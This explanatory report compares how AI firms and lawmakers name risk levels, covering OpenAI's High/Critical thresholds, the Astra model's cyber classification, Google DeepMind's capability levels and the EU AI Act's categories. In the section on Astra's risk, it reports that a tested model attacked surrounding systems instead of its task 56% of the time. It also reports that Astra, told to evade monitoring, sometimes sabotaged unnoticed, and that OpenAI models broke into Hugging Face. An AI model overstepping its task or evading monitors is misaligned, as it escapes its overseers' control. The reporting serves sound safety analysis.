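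On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Losing the old promise evidently did not prevent a pause, and in April the company had added a line to the policy making clear that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. But a halt to general releases is narrower than the earlier commitment, which also covered training. Anthropic may also set rules for the speed of development, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it is preparing a separate policy on this.

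## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind's capability levels

Anthropic ended up using its levels as names for safeguards. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" to describe what a model can do, but it first used the same words for levels of risk, and many people still read them that way. Both words are ordinary English, so readers are less likely to look them up than "ASL-3".

### Two scores for each model

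OpenAI (2023) introduced its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the framework, a model's risk in each of four areas could be Low, Medium, High or Critical. The areas were cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research without human help. "Low" meant the risk was not yet a significant problem, and "Critical" was the highest level of concern.

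A model had two scores in each area. To find the worst it could do, testers scored a version without safeguards, sometimes one trained specially for the misuse in question. They also ran the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below. The score without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft.

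A model could therefore be High before safeguards and Medium after them. This is close to WHO's distinction between initial and residual risk, and it gave the public a word for each. One newspaper could call a model high-risk and another could call it medium-risk, and both could be correct.

### From risk to capability

OpenAI dropped the double scores in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two thresholds, High and Critical, and both describe a model's capability. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

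| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or makes a biological weapon from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
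| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research better than any human, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

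OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds differ in kind as well as degree, although their names suggest only a difference in degree. In biology, High concerns helping novices make known weapons, whereas Critical is mostly about helping experts make new ones. A specialised model could in principle be very useful to experts but far too difficult for novices to use, so it would meet the description of Critical but not that of High.

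OpenAI also moved some of the thresholds while keeping the names. In 2023 a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version lowered the threshold to doing this in many well-defended critical systems. It raised the threshold for AI research. In 2023 a model would have been Critical if it could discover and confirm, entirely by itself, a way to halve the computing power needed for training, but this is no longer enough. Anyone comparing an old "Critical" rating with a new one would have to check the area to know which was more demanding.

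### What a model below "High" might still do

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would fall well short of this, even though that is four times the 50 people in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A model that could help with such an attack might therefore stay below High. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many harms below this level, so a model below High may still have safeguards.

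Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with warning scores it set in advance. If a model stays below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The group has then found only that the model did not cross a particular threshold, which does not mean that its danger is low.

A rating below High is more reassuring in some areas than in others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, accepts that models below High in self-improvement "aren't scary in this category". It expresses more concern about cybersecurity, where AI could give human hackers enormous help before it "automates" anything. It also describes the biology threshold as unclear, since it could refer to helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Because of this ambiguity, two experts could agree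 on everything a model can do but disagree about whether it is High.

Some dangers have no threshold because OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria. In 2023, a model as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country's opinions would have been rated High. OpenAI's framework now has no category name for that ability at any level.

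OpenAI still restricts political uses of its products and investigates influence campaigns. It also published a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and this framework covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). So a company can drop a danger from one list of named categories and continue to work on it under another.

### A name for the danger before safeguards

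OpenAI tests for "High" with a version of the model that almost never refuses and with the strongest settings and tools available. It treats the result as a minimum, since attackers may later find better ways of using the model. "High" therefore describes what someone might be able to do with a model if its safeguards failed.

OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards in a separate document, the Safeguards Report. If OpenAI's advisers decide that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the company may release the model, but that conclusion has no category name. The public now hears only "High", whereas under the 2023 scheme the model might have been "High before safeguards, Medium after".

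OpenAI has sometimes blurred the distinction between capability and risk. Its framework says it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a system with "High or Critical capability" without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, believe that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and still protect its model better than the competitor does. In the announcement published the same day, OpenAI called the competitor's model a "high-risk system", making the same substitution that some journalists make.

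### The dispute over "Low" and "Medium"

OpenAI said it had removed "Low" and "Medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is mostly right. Under the 2023 rules, nothing happened when a model went from Low to Medium. The boundary between Medium and High decided whether OpenAI could release a model, and the company kept a boundary there. The US terror alert scale also had lower levels that officials never used.

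One critic who had analysed both versions admitted that the lower levels might have served no purpose, since every new model would be at least Low, people agreed that Medium models were acceptable to release, and any decent model would be Medium by 2025. The critic still regretted losing them, because with four levels an outsider could place a model anywhere between harmless and Critical, ask how dangerous Medium really was, and see the whole scale in one chart. The critic also wanted companies to follow risks long before they became serious.

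OpenAI was thinking about what a category requires the company to do, while the critic was thinking about what other people could learn from it. "Medium" was only somewhat useful for informing other people. In cybersecurity, its definition could cover a model that made skilled hackers more than twice as fast at important tasks. That is more alarming than the word suggests, and a reader who saw only the name would not have known it. If nearly every model was Medium, the name also could not show which ones were getting close to High.

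Test scores can give specialists a better idea of how much room a model has left, because OpenAI publishes many of them with the scores that would count as a warning. Other people may supply the missing label themselves, as Pfeuffer's participants did with unlabelled products, and assume that a model below High is Medium, even though OpenAI abolished that level.

### From "treated as High" to "Critical"

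OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's models were approaching the High threshold in biology by June 2025. The following month, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The classification was precautionary, like Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

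OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model from February 2026, as the first that the company "treated as" High in cybersecurity. That wording leaves open whether the model had crossed the threshold. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model that OpenAI released with safeguards for High cyber capability. By August the company was using firmer language, saying it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical.

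The next model, Astra, went through several descriptions in less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said about Astra in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical capability |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold |
| 1 September | It now believed that Astra met the threshold |
| 3 September | It released Astra as its first model to reach Critical |

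On 7 August OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It thus applied much of the response tied to the category without giving the model the category's name. People learn more from this than from hearing a model called High before anyone knows whether it is, because they can see that the question is still open.

The evidence later became much stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, warns that this score may be inflated because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw testers gave it, then recalled a different one and used that.

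OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and, while taking the test, found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to move from ordinary user permissions to full control. These results are much closer to the definition of Critical than a perfect score on old flaws is, and they justify the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets".

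The classification applied to cybersecurity, but a reader who hears that Astra is "Critical" may think it reached the top level in everything. On a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, which OpenAI uses as an indicator for High capability in biology, Astra scored 48%, above the warning score of 36%. But it fell short of the warning score on all four of the newer tests for Critical capability in biology. On one of them, which tests how well a model predicts whether altered versions of a virus shell will assemble properly, the warning score was 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, no better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. OpenAI admits that choosing warning scores is difficult, and for three of the tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

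### Releasing a "Critical" model

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework, though Astra might already have reached that level. The company did not abandon Astra, but it delayed parts of the model's development and release. After other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it also stopped some training for two weeks.

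On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first Critical model and the most capable one it had "ever broadly deployed". These descriptions are consistent under the framework because OpenAI had decided that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but they would seem contradictory to someone who took "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release". OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers. Later that month, it used Astra to power Dots, its always-on personal agents.

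The old double scores would have made the release easier to understand. Astra would have been Critical before safeguards and, to qualify for release, no higher than Medium after them. We can't be sure it would have received that second score, since the 2023 rules required testers to repeat the evaluations with the safeguards in place. But OpenAI would have had to publish a category name for the risk it believed remained.

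The name "Critical" describes Astra's ability and not its safeguards, so it also does not show whether Astra leaves the public with more risk than GPT-5.6 Sol, the High model before it. When attackers used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of their requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra is a better hacker if its safeguards fail, and it is harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's monitors noticing.

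### How news reports used the names

Some journalists described capability as risk before OpenAI had classified any model as High in cybersecurity. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes the company as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability". OpenAI expected its models to keep improving, so "likely" was not unreasonable. But the headline changed "capability" to "risk" and kept the quotation marks around "high", which makes "high" cybersecurity risk look like OpenAI's own rating.

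When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capability, iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) reported in its headline that the model had reached the threshold, though its summary was accurate. The headline turned out to be right about three weeks later, but nobody had established that on 8 August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* covered the same announcement and wrote that Astra "could reach" the threshold, which kept the uncertainty and took no more space. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) preserved "cannot rule out" in its summary, but its title referred to critical risk instead of critical capabilities.

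Coverage in September was more accurate, perhaps because OpenAI had explained the threshold in plain language. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) called Critical a capability level and described what a model must be able to do to reach it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) did much the same. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* called Critical a "threat level", a phrase people associate with terrorism warnings and an attack that may be coming. But it also described the safeguards and restricted access, so readers could tell that OpenAI was not releasing an unrestricted hacking tool.

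In these examples, journalists handled the word better when they gave the definition beside it. That fits the experiments with climate reports, where numbers helped most when they appeared in the sentence itself. But a definition of Critical is longer than "greater than 90%" and rarely fits in a headline.

### Google's lower level

Google DeepMind also classifies models by capability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened the definitions the previous September to identify the threats that need the strictest oversight, but this did not settle how to handle lesser threats.

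In April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches the second level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it could significantly undermine human control. Because the threshold includes this uncertainty, a model can meet it without anyone showing that the model is dangerous.

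Unlike OpenAI's old "Medium", Google's lower level has consequences. If a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons, Google may release it outside the company only after judging that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. A model at a Critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that Google has reduced the severe risks enough. A company can answer OpenAI's complaint that lower levels have no practical effect by attaching requirements to them, as Google does.

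Google also goes further than OpenAI by concluding that models below every threshold pose acceptable risk, because they should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The lower, Tracked level for CBRN weapons gives this conclusion some support, but Google has no Tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation. A model could stay below the Critical level for cyberattacks and still help with an attack that caused significant harm, so the conclusion has less support there.

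The two companies also use the same words differently. OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" are areas of ability, such as cybersecurity, that it tests in every major model, while Google's "Tracked" levels are thresholds that a model may reach. "Critical" is more likely to confuse readers, because OpenAI uses it for the upper of two thresholds for severe harm, while Google uses it for all such thresholds, including ones that resemble OpenAI's "High".

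### One model in two vocabularies

Imagine that both companies test three versions of the same model, each more capable than the last. The first gives people with modest skills and resources useful help with a chemical attack that could kill a few hundred people, but no more. The second can also help them make a known biological weapon that could kill thousands. The third can also help an expert with modest resources develop a highly dangerous new biological weapon.

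| Version | OpenAI's name | Google's name |
|---|---|---|
| First | Probably none | CBRN uplift Tracked Capability Level |
| Second | High | Critical Capability Level: CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Third | Critical | Critical Capability Level: CBRN uplift level 1 |

The first row required some judgment. OpenAI's threshold includes known chemical threats without specifying their size, so someone could argue that the first version is already High. But the company designed the threshold around harm to thousands. Google does not say how many deaths separate "significant" from "severe", and a few hundred might fall on either side.

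If OpenAI announced the first version, the public would probably hear nothing about its weapons ability unless they read the test results. Google would tell them that it had reached a "tracked" level. They might think this meant the company was only monitoring it, but Google would also have had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable.

With the second version, readers would probably think Google had found something worse, because "Critical" sounds more serious than "High". Yet both companies would have tested the same model and found the same ability. If a politician proposed banning "critical" models, the ban would cover this model under Google's label but not under OpenAI's.

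The third version can do something new and much more dangerous, so OpenAI would change the model's category. Google would not, because "CBRN uplift level 1" already covers the new capability and there is no level 2. Google could still strengthen the safeguards, because it judges them by the risk that remains, but someone who followed only the category names would think nothing had changed.

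## "High-risk" in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's category depends on what the system is for, so a company can usually classify it without testing it. A program that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" whether it ranks them well or badly. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, test a model before they decide its category.

An AI system can count as "high-risk" under the Act without anyone having to estimate how likely that system is to cause harm or how severe the harm would be. Both the name and the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, would lead a reader to expect that somebody had found the system likely to cause harm or capable of causing serious harm.

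### How a system gets its category

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists several of them: social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools for anything other than medical or safety reasons. Explanations of the Act usually call the banned uses "unacceptable risk".

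High-risk systems are legal, but their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must meet extra requirements, including for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A system can enter the category through product safety law or through a list of uses. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of that part of the Act as it stood before a 2026 amendment, contains the rules for both.

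An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product covered by product safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. In these cases, the Act relies on decisions lawmakers had already made about which products need an outside check.

Annex III, the list of uses, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a system's intended purpose as the "only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under the list. The provider defines that purpose in its own documents and must classify the system before anyone uses it.

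A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk of harm. One might expect somebody to measure the risk at this point. But the four conditions for the exemption, any one of which is enough, again describe tasks:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
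- It prepares material for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In other cases the provider decides whether its own system qualifies, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons, but the provider doesn't need their approval first.

### Classifying a hiring tool

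Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the applicants ranked by score and decides whom to interview.

The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the program is an AI system and what the provider intends it for. This program is an AI system because it learned to score people from past applications, and the company sells it for choosing among applicants. Article 5 does not ban that use, and the program is not part of a regulated product such as a medical device. But its intended use is on the list of high-risk uses. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates among the listed recruitment uses, and the Commission's page about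 employment gives a job matching and ranking tool as an example.

The company might claim the exemption by arguing that the program only prepares a decision for the recruiter. However, Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a person has the final say. A recruiter with 300 applications is unlikely to read the one the program scores lowest. The claim would almost certainly fail anyway, because scoring people on their personal details is a form of profiling. Promising that a person will check every score would not take the program out of the category either, since human oversight is required for high-risk systems.

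Other programs for the same employer would get different results.

| What the company sells | Category |
|---|---|
| A program that scores applicants and wrongly puts 30% of the suitable ones near the bottom | High-risk |
| The same program, improved so that it makes this mistake with 1% of them | High-risk |
| A program that puts CVs into a standard format without assessing anyone | Probably exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
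| A program that infers employees' emotions at work to help decide promotions | Prohibited |

Cutting the error rate from 30% to 1% would matter a great deal to applicants, but it would not change the program's category. That makes sense because the program might do much worse with applicants from another country or profession, and a rejected applicant has no way to find out. The company should have to keep checking the program even when its first results are excellent.

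### What the name describes

The Act's term "high-risk AI system" makes the risk sound like a property of the software. "High-risk use" would be more accurate. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a bank's system for judging whether individuals can repay a loan is high-risk. Assessing a company's owner only because the owner is backing a loan to the company is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, since the company is the main beneficiary. The same software could make the same mistake about the same person in both cases.

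When lawmakers wrote the list, they judged the risk of whole types of use. Estimating the risk of a particular system is one of the duties that follow from the high-risk category. Fry explains that the provider of a high-risk system must set up a process for identifying risks and estimating how likely they are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The imaginary regulator with the 10% threshold, by contrast, measured the risk before assigning the category.

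"High-risk" is therefore best read as "used for something where mistakes could seriously harm people". South Korea's name for a similar category, "high-impact", is closer to this meaning.

The hiring tool is also still called "high-risk" after its provider has met every requirement, even though the requirements are supposed to make it more accurate and less likely to discriminate, and the remaining risk may be small. The Commission evidently expects some misunderstanding, because its draft guidelines explain that high-risk does not mean prohibited and that the requirements should promote trust in these systems. An employer that avoided every product called "high-risk" as a precaution might end up with one that its provider had wrongly exempted.

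### Three levels or four

Sources differ on how many risk levels the Act has. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) lists three: unacceptable, high and minimal. *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) lists four, including "limited risk" for systems such as chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (July 2026) also list four, but describe the extra category as "AI systems posing transparency risks".

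Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, traces the term "limited risk" to a diagram that the Commission uses to explain the Act, a pyramid with unacceptable risk at the top and minimal risk at the bottom. It is not a category in the Act itself, which explicitly defines only the high-risk level. The diagram uses "limited risk" for a set of transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine. Gasiola argues that these duties apply alongside the risk levels.

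If the company adds a chat window to the hiring tool where applicants answer questions, the tool is still high-risk, and the company must also make sure applicants know they are talking to an AI system. A pyramid puts each system on one level, so someone who finds chatbots under "limited risk" could easily conclude that only the lighter duties apply. Schnitzer and colleagues kept the four names but designed their classification software so that a system could be both high-risk and limited-risk.

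Gil Gasiola also thinks the diagram leaves out a level, which he calls "non-high risk". It covers systems that qualify for the exemption, because their providers have separate duties to document and register them. Adding it would bring the total back to four, though not the same four as in the Commission's diagram.

Even specialists have mistaken the diagram's term "limited risk" for a legal one. The law firm WilmerHale's *Limited-Risk AI* (2024) refers to limited-risk systems "in the meaning of the AI Act", and *Zooming in on AI*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes them "as defined by the AI Act". The duties for these systems are real, so the mistake may not harm the firms' clients. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also presents four levels in *Risk levels*.

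The names of the lower levels have also changed. According to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, the Commission's pyramid for its original proposal had a level called "Low Risk" above one called "Minimal or No Risk". "Low Risk" was later renamed "limited". A reader who saw "low", "limited" and "minimal" in separate articles would struggle to tell which was the lowest, or that two of them named the same level. Readers of climate reports had similar trouble putting "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in order.

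### What the public makes of the same systems

Lima and colleagues asked members of the public to judge the kinds of AI system the Act classifies. They recruited 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, and analysed answers from 1,413. They wrote short descriptions of 48 systems, of which the Act would ban 10, treat 26 as high-risk and treat 12 as minimal-risk. Each participant read four randomly chosen descriptions.

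For every system, participants rated the risk to 13 things that EU law protects, such as their health, their personal data and democracy, on a scale from 0 ("no risk at all") to 6 ("extreme risk"). They then chose whether the system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

Average risk ratings were moderate for all 13 protected things, ranging from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for personal data. The ratings differed little between the legal categories. The largest gap between banned and minimal-risk systems was about two-thirds of a point, for personal liberty. For 10 of the 13 protected things, the difference between banned and high-risk systems was not statistically significant.

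Few people wanted bans. The researchers' estimates imply that about 9% of answers favoured banning a minimal-risk system, compared with 14% for a high-risk one and 18% for one that the Act prohibits. Support for a ban peaked at about one in four, for systems such as one that alters a person's face in a political advertisement to influence voters. But even for minimal-risk systems, such as programs that summarise books or recommend films, about 89% of answers favoured either regulation or a ban.

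The researchers gave participants the Act's definition of risk and checked that they had understood it. They did not show participants the Act's categories, and described each system only by its purpose. The results therefore show a mismatch between public opinion and the Act's levels, but they can't show whether the category names affect people's judgments.

The mismatch partly results from the method. Each person saw only four systems, so they had little chance to compare them. Each description was a single line long, and Lima and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined several versions of a system and rated it cautiously. Some legal distinctions also depend on a few words. The Act bans a system that helps the police predict from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, but classes one that uses a criminal record as high-risk. Most people would probably find the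 two about equally worrying.

The question about regulation was also very broad. "Regulated in some way" could mean anything from an on-screen notice to the full set of high-risk duties, and it was the moderate option between a ban and no regulation. Participants rated the Act's specific requirements as important for all kinds of system, at around 4 out of 6 or higher, so their support extended to specific rules as well as regulation in general.

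In an earlier consultation, in 2020, the Commission asked whether it should limit compulsory requirements to high-risk AI. Lima and colleagues report that 55% of businesses agreed, but only 39% of citizens. The 406 citizens who answered had chosen to take part, so they may not represent Europeans in general. Still, this result, like the previous one, suggests that many people would be surprised by how little the Act requires of a system below "high-risk".

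### How companies respond to the name

Companies can misread "high-risk" too. Mondaq's *The EU's new high-risk AI rulebook* reports that many organisations assumed any AI they used in an area such as recruitment was automatically high-risk. They confused the name of an area with the name of the category. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* gives employers a more useful rule of thumb: a system is likely to be high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career, and likely not to be if it only handles logistics.

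Schnitzer and colleagues studied employees who tried to classify AI systems themselves. The researchers built a website that asked questions based on the Act and then suggested a category. At a company with more than 100,000 employees, 11 people first used it on their own projects while the researchers watched, and another 67 then used it alone. Participants had trouble interpreting the legal definitions and working out what the Act covered, and clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably. Employees of a small firm without legal staff might find the task harder.

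Providers have some control over whether a system counts as high-risk, because the category depends on the purpose they declare. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026) advises companies to coordinate their contracts and promotional materials so that a system is not "inadvertently categorised as high-risk". This is sensible advice for a company whose salespeople exaggerate what a product does. But a less honest company could use it to market an applicant-ranking program as a tool for "organising" applications, without telling employers that it also ranks people.

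Legal scholars have criticised the Act for relying too much on companies to certify themselves. Lima and colleagues share this concern about the exemption, because the company that would have to pay to meet the high-risk duties also decides whether its system poses a significant risk.

The Commission has tried to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts. Suppose the hiring company split its program into one part that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the job advertisement and a third that sorts the results. Each part might seem to perform only a narrow procedural task. Under the draft guidelines, the three would count as a single system if together they influenced decisions about applicants, so the company could not exempt them one by one. How well this works will depend on enforcement, which has not begun.

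The main defence of a fixed category is legal certainty, which Fry lists among the Act's official aims. A company can find out before it builds a hiring tool that the duties will apply, and the classification is the same in every EU country. If the category depended on a measured probability of harm, the company would have to build the tool first, and could then argue with each regulator about how to test it. Fry also argues that certain AI technologies involve so much uncertainty that nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the harm would be. She means this as a criticism of risk-based regulation, but it is also a reason to prefer a list of uses to a score.

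The classification still leaves some uncertainty. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on it and issued only a draft on 19 May, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The draft's section on the listed uses alone is nearly 150 pages long.

Legal certainty is a reason to have a list, but companies would know their duties just as well if the category were called "regulated uses" instead of "high-risk". The word "risk" does help justify the law. Gil Gasiola explains that EU law requires restrictions on business to be proportionate, and that the Act defines AI so broadly that it covers many harmless programs, so lawmakers needed a reason to put heavy duties on only some of them. But they could have given that reason in the text of the Act without naming the category after it.

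### "Systemic risk" and the count of computation

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies can adapt to many tasks. It calls the most capable of these models "with systemic risk". In the Act, systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, because the models are so widely used or because they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. In finance, the term usually means a risk that could bring down a whole network of banks.

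The Act's category of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" has a numerical threshold, unlike "high-risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

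Developers can easily count the computation used to train a model, and can predict it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from less. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", by contrast, depend on tests of what a model can do. A reader who hears that a model has "systemic risk" will probably assume that someone found a danger in it, when its training may only have exceeded a set amount of computation.

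The Act classifies models separately from their uses, so its categories can combine in unexpected ways. A program that summarises books is minimal-risk under the Act even if it runs on a model with systemic risk, and the hiring tool would be high-risk even if it ran on a small model that no one would consider a systemic risk. "High-risk" and "systemic risk" both contain the word "risk", and readers can't tell from either name whether it describes a model or a use.

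### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, not because anyone had found the systems less risky than lawmakers had thought.

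The amendment kept the name "high-risk" but changed which systems it covers. Lawmakers were concerned that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could bring too many systems into the category. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is now outside the definition, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs an independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to safety, such as possible interference with radio signals. Under the old wording, AI in such a product could have been "high-risk".

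Providers must still register systems that they exempt, but with less information. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems that can readily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it.

The postponement covers both the classification rules in Article 6 and the duties that follow from them. Companies, lawyers and journalists will therefore have called hiring tools "high-risk" for years before the category has any legal effect on those tools. Some tools will be exempt from the duties even then. For example, a company that first sells its tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply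 by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

AI that serves as a safety component in a factory machine can still be high-risk under the Act, but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. By the end of that year, the "high-risk" category could include a new hiring tool subject to the Act's full set of duties, an unchanged tool from 2027 subject to none of them, and a machine safety system subject to similar duties under the machinery law.

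## Replacing "high-risk" with "high-impact" in Korea and the United States

South Korea based much of its AI law on the EU's, and its lawmakers first used the EU's term, "high-risk". They changed it to "high-impact" in November 2024, when a National Assembly committee merged 19 bills into one (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). The Assembly passed the law, known in English as the AI Basic Act or AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The US government adopted "high-impact" in 2025 for AI that federal agencies use. Colorado dropped "high-risk" in 2026 but replaced it with a different term.

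### Why Korea changed the word

Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who proposed "high-impact", said that the two terms cover much the same industries and that the difference is philosophical. In Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, an interview from shortly before the law passed, Lee explained that a law can put duties on the people who build or use a service and still leave out others whom the service affects. Lee gave the example of a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a voice model. The celebrity may never use the product but still needs protection.

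Bizhankook's *The Reasons Behind Growing Criticism of the “Ambiguous” AI Framework Act* quotes Jung Joon-hwa, a legislative researcher, giving a more practical reason. Jung said the committee wanted a neutral expression to soften the negative image of "risk", and that this had worked to some extent, but gave no figures. Both explanations may be true, since lawmakers can want to protect more people and also want a word that frightens companies less. Park traces the term "high-impact" to a Canadian AI bill that lapsed on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the Korean law passed.

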